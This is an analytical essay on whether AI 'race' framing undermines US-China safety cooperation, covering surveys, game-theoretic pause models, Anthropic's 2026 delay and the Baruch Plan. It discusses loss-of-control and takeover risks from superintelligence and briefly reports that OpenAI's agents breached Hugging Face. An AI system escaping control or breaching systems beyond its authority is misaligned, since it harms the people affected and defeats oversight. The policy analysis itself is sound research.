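The one effect Zhang and Dafoe reported was that the article on arms-race risks reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure is the relative fall in the average score, from 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale spanning four points. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, and Zhang and Dafoe describe the decrease as slight in their summary.

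The confidence interval appears only in a chart, but a rough calculation from the response counts puts it at about 0.03 to 0.30 points, which only narrowly excludes zero. With six effects estimated (three articles and two statements), one result this strong could easily have arisen by chance. It probably wouldn't survive the correction for multiple tests used elsewhere in the same survey. Another reason for doubt is that the "common humanity" article contained the same warning about accidents and had no effect, although only Musk was quoted blaming competition between countries.

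The nationalist article had no clear effect on responses to either statement. This is only weak evidence that nationalist messages are harmless. Support for cooperation was slightly lower among the article's readers, as the framing hypothesis predicts, and with about 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

A bigger problem with using this result to judge race framing is that the control group had also read about an arms race. The experiment therefore tested whether a nationalist argument adds anything once people already think there is a race, not what happens when nobody mentions one.

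The respondents did not treat competition and cooperation as opposites. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of only −0.05 between support for more military AI and support for cooperating with China. The correlation was a little stronger, at −0.12, among people who had read about the risks of an arms race.

### Newer experiments and surveys

Framing can change what people think about AI rules. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans different messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Nobody seems to have run an experiment of that size on race framing and AI safety cooperation. The nearest recent attempt, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42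 people from a single online community to predict American and Chinese cooperation, rather than to say whether they supported it.

A September 2023 experiment tested warnings about China in general on 3,335 American Democrats and Republicans. Some read a summary of intelligence reports that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its companies, while a control group read no report. Readers of the warnings were more supportive of restricting scientific exchange with China, reducing trade and increasing military spending, whether the warnings came from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or non-partisan experts. But they were not significantly more likely to call China a threat. The warnings may have worked by reminding them of a threat that most already believed in.

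This is the best experimental support for the framing hypothesis, because scientific exchange is close to the first of the five steps of safety cooperation. The experiment shows that official warnings can make the public less willing to share science with China. But the warnings contained claims about China's actions as well as a framing of them, and the experiment measured opinions immediately afterwards. It therefore can't show whether calling AI a race, without new claims about China, would have the same effect, or whether the effect would last until a negotiation.

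In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 about what they want from AI regulation. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulations that varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Overall, a regulation that favoured safety was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that favoured innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features.

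In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position, as they do in trade. In trade experiments in both countries, Schweinberger (2022) found support for the idea that Americans are more critical of economic cooperation because they worry that China gains more from it. Lundgren and Tallberg's explanation fits the rivalry hypothesis. But people in the two leading countries have probably heard the most about an AI race, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary how they described the competition, so their survey can't separate the effect of the rivalry from the effect of the race framing.

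Opinion polls are more useful for judging one of Xiao's three mechanisms, that leaders who describe a race can't easily propose joint work without looking weak. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April most American voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Answers to forced choices depend heavily on the wording, so the size of that majority means little. Still, an American president who agreed to limits on AI would probably have more public support than the talk in Washington suggests.

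### The China argument in American politics

Opponents of SB 1047, the California bill on testing powerful models before release, said it would help China take the lead. State legislators passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings. The opponents' campaign material shows that they thought the China argument would persuade people, but it doesn't show that the argument changed Newsom's mind.

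Americans have heard that they shouldn't regulate AI because China will get ahead, but also because China regulates it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Rijul Gupta, the head of the company DeepMedia AI, who cautioned senators against adopting regulations that China had put in place. If China can be cited against regulation whatever it does, the argument about China probably does little to explain why people oppose regulation.

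Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the problem is much wider. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules because they expect faster development to make them more secure. He argues that this makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules slow developers down, and the extra speed does more for national security than the rules did.

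Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons. His point about security is the strongest, because an American model that helps a terrorist is dangerous to Americans whether or not the United States leads China in AI. The other two are less certain, because models with similar test scores can differ more in practical use, and Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, not AI.

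Abiri hasn't shown that race framing causes governments to make this sacrifice, even if he is right that it is not worth making. His evidence is mainly statements in which officials and companies give the race as a reason for lighter rules. He also thinks the idea survives because companies want less oversight and politicians want simple stories. If so, many of the same people would have opposed the rules anyway and found another argument, such as jobs. The China argument also doesn't always succeed. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, after supporters warned of losing to China, but it never became law.

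### Does the race framing make itself true?

If race framing affects cooperation through the other side's reaction, the evidence should come from China. One useful piece of testimony comes from Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

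This is almost exactly what the framing hypothesis predicts, since the words themselves weakened the Americans' most likely partners. But it is a second-hand account of one unnamed person's view, with no example of a guardrail that Beijing dropped as a result. A Chinese participant also had some reason to blame Washington in front of an American. Fourteen months later Beijing agreed to the incident channel, so the Action Plan had not completely discredited safety work with the United States.

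Rendall and colleagues share Ó hÉigeartaigh's larger worry that the race narrative could become self-fulfilling by making China feel compelled to race. Americans would then see the Chinese programme and conclude that they had been right all along.

The first half of this has a precedent with the countries reversed, because American officials cited China's 2017 plan to justify their push to win. So competitive language in one country can become a reason for policy in the other. But the Americans were also reacting to China's spending and growing technical ability, and the Chinese could likewise be reacting to American actions such as the chip controls. To show that the language has an effect apart from those actions, researchers would need evidence such as an internal Chinese document that cites American race language as a reason to pursue superintelligence.

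A change of language could also achieve only a limited amount. Amadori and colleagues quote the argument that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If that is right, those companies would have much the same reason to hurry even without any politician mentioning China, although politicians might then find it easier to regulate them.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Officials' language and decisions can change together even if the language has no effect on the decisions. If a Chinese company released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, American officials would probably talk more about a race and also become less willing to share test methods. The change of president in 2025 doesn't isolate the effect of language either, because the new administration also brought different officials and a trade war.

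The events of 2026 are more informative, because the language stayed competitive while cooperation increased. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reported that John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, told a hearing it was "essential" to keep "a decisive lead in the AI race". The administration used similar language while it restarted talks with Beijing. This rules out the simplest version of the framing hypothesis, that race language prevents official talks. Race language could still have discouraged cooperation, but by less than growing fear of AI encouraged it.

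Less official cooperation also continued. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how American and Chinese researchers kept working together on AI governance during a political freeze that stopped climate and arms-control channels. It attributes this partly to shared technical risks and close personal networks. But the research rarely reached policymakers, so this is weak evidence about how race language affects governments.

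Public opinion is an equally imperfect guide to how governments decide. Ministers and their advisers know more than survey respondents, receive secret briefings and answer to their superiors. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did, but most of them presumably had no experience of negotiating with China.

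A September 2026 survey came closer to the people who make these decisions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, more than a third called the lack of international norms for military AI "extremely concerning", and no one gave any other risk that rating. People can evidently work in a competitive field and still want international rules. But the survey didn't vary the framing, so it can't show whether framing changes practitioners' views. An experiment that split a sample of this size into two groups of about 50 could detect only a large effect.

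Race language may also affect some politicians much more than others. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in Washington in spring 2026 and called for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reported. Around the same time, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. He then led the American side in talks with China. Sanders's experience supports Xiao's claim that race language makes joint work politically damaging, while Bessent's suggests that an official known for wanting to win can avoid most of that damage.

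## Can a state that puts its own interest first still choose restraint?

A government that cares only about its own country can still have good reason to hold back on AI, depending on what it expects to gain by racing, how bad it thinks an accident would be, and what it expects its rival to do. Many supporters of race framing think restraint is obviously against the national interest. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

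Edward Roussel and colleagues quote that reply in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and test the idea behind it with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Game theory can show what a self-interested government would have to believe before it stopped racing, and race framing may change those beliefs. It can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

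### Fear, greed and the security dilemma

Suppose two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing brings victory if the rival pauses and avoids defeat if the rival races. Both therefore race, although both would be better off if both paused. Neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to pause, because each gains by breaking its own.

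In a trust game, each side prefers mutual restraint to winning a race alone, but will race if it expects the other to. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. The game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays in place, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. States in a trust game race because they fear the rival will, so good evidence that the rival is pausing can change their minds. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would rather win alone, the same evidence makes racing more tempting.

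The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) to explain why states that want only to be safe may still arm against each other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other responds and both end up worse off. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when states couldn't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI meets at least the second condition, since a model that finds software flaws is equally useful for repairing them and for exploiting them.

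American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma of this kind. This is plausible if both countries would settle for safety, but not if either wants dominance, because the other would then be right to feel threatened.

### When does pausing pay?

The first formal model of an AI race was *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). In their model, competitors neglect safety in order to get ahead, and knowing more about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely. Roussel and colleagues build on it, but they allow a catastrophe to cost more than victory is worth. Their model has four main variables:

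- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better off the winner is than the loser. It runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- Uncertainty is how far the result depends on something other than the capability gap.

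A state that pauses takes no risk at all. One that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs both states C. If s is a state's own chance of avoiding catastrophe after a win (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races) and r is its rival's, the state can expect:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The 15% is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%, though between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. None of these figures measures the model's input, which is how much more dangerous it is to race than to pause.

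Depending on the variables, the two states end up in one of four "worlds":

| World | Frontrunner | Laggard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to | Pauses if it expects the frontrunner to |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

Under the published formulas, two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest both race if C is below about 1.6, both pause if it is above about 8.9, and face a trust game in between. These thresholds assume the lower of the paper's two levels of uncertainty. At the higher level, the trust game runs from about 0.8 to 2.2, so a much smaller catastrophe is enough to make pausing worthwhile.

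Roussel and colleagues interpret this last result as showing that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible encourages restraint. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from their model, because one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so neither can race towards something that turns out to be impossible. The variable instead measures how much the extra speed from racing improves a state's chances of winning, and racing is less attractive when that improvement is small.

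### A worked example

The effect of W is easier to see in a simpler example with made-up numbers. Two equal states can each race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. Each state that races adds an independent 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both states by C, and a racer beats a pausing rival 90% of the time.

If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 1 − W/2. A state that races alone can expect 0.85(1 − 0.1W) − 0.15C, and its pausing rival can expect 0.85(1 − 0.9W) − 0.15C. If both race, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, and each can expect 0.7225(1 − W/2) − 0.2775C. This is what a state can expect when the winner takes everything (W = 1):

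| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Races alone | Pauses alone | Both race | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C = 1 | 0.500 | 0.615 | −0.065 | 0.084 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| C = 2 | 0.500 | 0.465 | −0.215 | −0.194 | Trust game |
| C = 3 | 0.500 | 0.315 | −0.365 | −0.471 | Both pause |

Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ [0.85(1 − 0.1W) − (1 − W/2)] / 0.15

and the best reply to a rival that races if

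C ≥ [0.7225(1 − W/2) − 0.85(1 − 0.9W)] / 0.1275.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), these thresholds are about 1.77 and 2.17, and values between them produce a trust game. If a safe loser still gets half of what the winner gets (W = 0.5), the thresholds are about 0.38 and 0.58. So a government that believes the winner takes everything will keep racing even when the possible catastrophe is more than four times as bad as one that would stop a government with the milder belief.

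The same effect appears if the risk varies while a catastrophe stays exactly as bad as a win is good (C = 1). A government that thinks the loser keeps half will pause alongside a pausing rival once it puts the risk from racing at 10%, but one that thinks the loser gets nothing will not pause until it puts the risk at 21%.

Race framing could reduce cooperation in this way even if chips, armies and accident risks all stayed the same. If leaders come to believe that second place is worthless, they need to see about twice the danger before restraint serves their interest. But if W really is close to 1, race framing describes the stakes correctly, and the rivalry itself explains the lack of restraint.

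In the example's trust game, a state with C = 1.8 should pause only if it is at least 90% confident that its rival will too. At C = 2.1, it needs to be only about 15% confident. A moderate increase in fear of an accident can therefore substitute for a very large increase in trust.

Trust games are much less common in this example than in the Roussel model because the example assumes that every racer adds danger, while Roussel and colleagues count only the winner's risk. In their model, a state that joins a race its rival is going to win adds no danger. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face long before anyone had won the race, which suggests that the example's assumption is closer to the truth. If so, a state has more reason to hold back even when its rival doesn't.

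### How long would a lead last?

Since so much depends on W, it matters whether winning would bring a lasting advantage. Arbel and Tokson think it wouldn't, because AI knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Companies also learn by distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On this view, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its competitors.

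Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. They attribute this to industrial capacity and manufacturing skill that outsiders can't easily copy. Frontier AI is partly like these cases because it depends on chips as well as ideas, and this is the main reason for using export controls to keep a lead.

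Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* that a state might need to be far ahead, not just first, to dominate the others. A military using the most advanced future AI might easily defeat one using today's AI, but gain little advantage over a rival only one generation behind. Staying several generations ahead is hard when the rival can steal the model. They report that observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, and that stopping a determined, well-resourced government requires level five.

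The strongest reply is that AI may soon improve itself. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think continued scaling would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth about five years of progress at the old rate. The trailing state might copy everything within six months and still be far behind whenever it mattered.

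Writing in May 2026, Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement is the best case for a lasting lead, but they doubt that it would produce exponential growth, because computing power has had diminishing returns and a self-improving system would still need hardware and electricity. Two months later, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". Leads have been short-lived so far, but the companies' belief, though not proof, makes it unwise to assume that they will stay that way.

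But fast self-improvement also makes racing more dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely rapidly, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. In the worked example, raising W from 0.5 to 1 moves the threshold for a mutual pause from 0.38 to 1.77 if the risk from racing stays at 15%, but only to 0.43 if that risk doubles to 30%. So self-improvement strengthens the case for racing only if a state can speed up without making an accident much more likely.

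### Lead first, then bargain

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known case for leading first in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed an "entente" in which democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. He hoped this would produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position after the Soviet collapse. Semafor reported in January 2026 that he still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, with the help of chip controls, while taking care to avoid catastrophe.

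The Roussel model partly supports this, since self-interest can lead a state that is well ahead to pause. If the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both sides pause, uncertainty is low and the winner takes everything, then at C = 2 the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races in either case, because racing against a frontrunner that pauses raises its own chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It would not join a mutual pause until C reached about 3.6.

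A leading state that wants the laggard to stop therefore has to make losing less bad. If C = 1, the laggard in this case would join a pause only if a safe loss were worth at least 56% as much as a win. Amodei's offer to share the benefits makes losing more acceptable, but his hope for permanent superiority makes it less so. Chinese leaders who remember the fall of the Soviet Communist Party in 1991 may pay more attention to his hope for superiority.

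The offer is also hard to trust, because it is a promise about what the leader will do once nobody can make it keep its promises. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the calculation when survival is at stake. Rendall and colleagues see another problem in Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States build a lead and then "cash in" part of it for safety. His plan depends on the American government regarding safety as an important goal, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

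### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival states would sabotage any project that looked likely to give one of them dominance, and that the threat of sabotage could deter them all from starting one. Schmidt and Wang had both earlier urged Washington to win the AI race, but the paper compared a race between several powers to "global Russian roulette".

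The threat of sabotage works by making a state less likely to win if it races alone. If sabotage cut a lone racer's chance of beating a pausing rival from 90% to 70%, the threshold for a mutual pause in the worked example would fall from 1.77 to 0.63. Neither state would need to trust the other's intentions.

The example leaves out the danger that sabotage leads to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could gain time but would probably be temporary, because better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without the large data centres that are easiest to disrupt. Both sides would also have to understand the threat before anyone carried it out, and a government that wrongly suspected a secret project might attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would be believable, because they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that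 seems harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, but by then there might be little time for deterrence to work.

### The case for mutual restraint

Katzke and Futerman accept, as supporters of a race to superintelligence do, that the technology would bring military dominance and that governments understand this. They argue that these same beliefs make a race self-defeating. A rival that expects permanent defeat has reason to attack the project. A technology that can overpower armies would threaten its own maker if it escaped control. Even a controlled system would endanger the democracy it was meant to protect, because it would give the few people running it enormous power at home.

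They conclude that the race is a trust game. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. So a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

But they also describe a case in which self-interest favors building superintelligence. Suppose the US government believes that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if the United States doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, with results the US government considers equally bad. A self-interested government would then go ahead, unless it thought that stopping would make a Chinese project much less likely.

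Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game by changing its payoffs. The payoffs start at 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3 because dominance is uncertain. They then raise mutual restraint to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. They caution that only the order of the numbers matters.

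The result depends more on the last step, in which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the benefits of successful cooperation, than the paper's emphasis on the dangers of racing suggests. Before that step, a state whose rival shows restraint gets a payoff of 3 whether or not it races, and a state whose rival races does better by racing too. A state therefore never does worse by racing and sometimes does better. The game becomes a trust game only once the benefits of cooperation are added, and their opponents doubt that cooperation can succeed.

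Their later paper with Matthew Rendall relies less on this step, because it recommends some measures that a state can take alone. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even a selfish government has a reason to share what it learns about keeping AI under control. This also holds in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the shared research doesn't make the rival's AI more powerful.

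These papers support one another less than the same number of independent papers would. Dung is an author of three of them, including the Roussel paper, and two of Roussel's other co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited. Who wrote the papers doesn't affect the mathematics, but it might have affected the choice of 15% and the assumption that a pause is perfectly safe.

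None of these arguments requires a government to put humanity ahead of its own country. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a popular version of Katzke and Futerman's case, suggests that Trump's style of foreign policy might suit the task, and advises him to take a strong stand against superintelligence at home and abroad and force China to negotiate. The article frames AI policy around the national interest but not as a race, and it recommends more cooperation than any summit has produced.

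### What the models leave out

Governments act on the danger they perceive, which may be very different from the real one. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and they cite expert warnings, opinion polls and government action. But the government actions they describe date from 2023 and 2024, and include President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump rescinded as one of his first acts in office. The incident channel of 2026 is better evidence for their view, though agreeing to receive warnings is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to pause.

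The two governments may also judge the danger differently. In the worked example with W = 1, a government that puts C at 3 pauses and one that puts it at 1 races, so the more worried government pauses alone. It would then have a selfish reason to show its rival the evidence for its fears. Exchanging information is the least demanding of the five steps of safety cooperation, but it could change how much both sides value a limit.

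Most of these models have only two players. If five states raced in the worked example, each adding a 15% risk, the chance of catastrophe would be 56%. The higher risk makes restraint more valuable, but having more rivals makes it harder to rely on. If a state has four rivals and each is 90% likely to pause, the chance that all four do is only 66%. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players to their own model would make a moratorium harder to sustain. For now, so few countries can build frontier AI that a two-player model is a reasonable simplification for states, though not for companies.

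States aren't single actors either. A president facing an election may care more about this year's growth than about a catastrophe in ten years. If superintelligence would concentrate power at home, as Katzke and Futerman fear, the people in charge of an American project could gain much more from winning than ordinary Americans would. Their W would then be higher than the country's, and they would race when the national interest favoured a pause.

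In the Roussel model, each side also chooses only once and cannot check on the other. A real government could pause, watch its rival and start again if it saw signs of cheating, so pausing is less risky than it is in the model, as long as cheating is visible in time. The model's assumption that a pause removes all danger, by contrast, makes pausing look more attractive than it is. A pause that ends before anyone knows how to control superintelligence only postpones the risk, and a government that expected this would have less reason to give up its place in the race.

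### Anthropic's six weeks

Companies face the same choice as states, and in November 2026 Anthropic showed limited restraint. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a follow-up to his September call for slower AI development. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful AI to projects such as alignment.

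Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). By those figures, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. Supporters of leading first say a leader should do this, and the delay counts against the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible.

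The restraint may have done Anthropic little harm. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, which cited Reuters. A company that markets itself as careful can gain customers, staff and political goodwill by slowing down. A government has fewer such rewards, especially if it has told voters that speed matters most.

The delay also did little to slow AI as a whole. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that Anthropic's other research continued. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Gould and Bostock (2026),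 in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that if Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is not an independent check. Both estimates are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had argued the world needed.

He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. Under this plan, if China were determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This makes sense in a trust game, because the pause gives the rival a reason to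 believe the United States is serious, and the United States can still resume if the rival keeps racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the pause would only give away part of the lead.

Restraint might give away less than it seems to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less to steal. Their argument applies to restraint the leakiness that Arbel and Tokson describe. It should hold as long as Chinese developers depend on American advances, but would no longer hold if they took the lead.

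The employees who signed the July statement wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and asked Washington to support an international effort to make deliberate slowing possible. In September, after Anthropic had made some temporary changes of pace, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

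A rule that bound every American developer could achieve far more than one company's delay. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies shift much of their computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and doing safety research, with independent auditors checking the split. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By Amodei's figures, that delay would use up the entire American lead unless China slowed down too.

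## How did nuclear rivals come to agree on limits?

The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for war with each other for more than forty years, and for most of that time they also had agreements about nuclear weapons. Their first attempt at an agreement, in 1946, failed. Only the United States had the atomic bomb at the time, and it offered to give the bomb up only after the Soviet Union had opened its territory and abandoned its own project.

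### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946 the US State Department asked a group of consultants how the world might control atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, drafted much of their answer, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The group did not think inspectors alone could stop a country from turning a uranium industry into a weapons industry. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, while countries kept their power stations and peaceful research. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the authority would also have spread its plants among countries, so that no country would have a large head start on building a bomb if the arrangement collapsed.

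President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN. Baruch kept the authority but reduced its role and added penalties. Under the plan he presented on 14 June 1946, events would have happened in roughly this order:

1. The authority surveys raw materials such as uranium, including those in the Soviet Union.
2. The authority takes over the activities most dangerous to world security and licenses or inspects the rest. Private companies do the mining and refining.
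3. Any country that breaks the rules faces "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto it.
4. The United States eliminates its own bombs, but only once the authority can ensure that no other country is able to build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

The main problem was the order of the steps. After the survey, Washington would have known where the Soviet uranium was without giving up anything comparable, so it could have stopped there and lost little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made a similar complaint at the time. He thought Moscow could bargain only with what Americans didn't know about its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Baruch wanted both kinds of information before deciding whether to continue.

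Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, punish violators under their own domestic laws, and keep the veto. The United States would have lost its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But Moscow could veto it in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

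### Why Moscow refused

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan in October 1946 as a device for maintaining the American monopoly. The terms largely support him, but Stalin would probably have rejected fairer terms too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In November 1946 Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection, but he wanted inspection to operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

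The Soviet Union had good reason to fear inspections. In the late 1940s American planners knew so little about the country that they struggled to choose targets there, and inspectors would have told them more. Several American generals and newspaper columnists were calling for a preventive war. The Americans also had something to hide. One of their war plans from January 1946 assumed that the air force could use 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

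Secrecy also made the United States less willing to bargain. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, controlled access to information about it, and he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Scientists such as Vannevar Bush expected one much sooner, but secrecy rules stifled their objections. Truman believed Groves, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A government that expects to keep a monopoly for twenty years has little reason to trade it away, so this mistake may have mattered more than any public talk of beating the Russians.

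Domestic politics contributed too. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable, and Baruch rewrote the consultants' plan partly because he refused to be its "messenger boy". News of Soviet spies in February 1946 reduced public support for sharing anything. Baruch then insisted so strongly on abolishing the veto that he left himself little room to compromise. His critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because the other countries could go to war against a treaty violator without the Security Council's permission.

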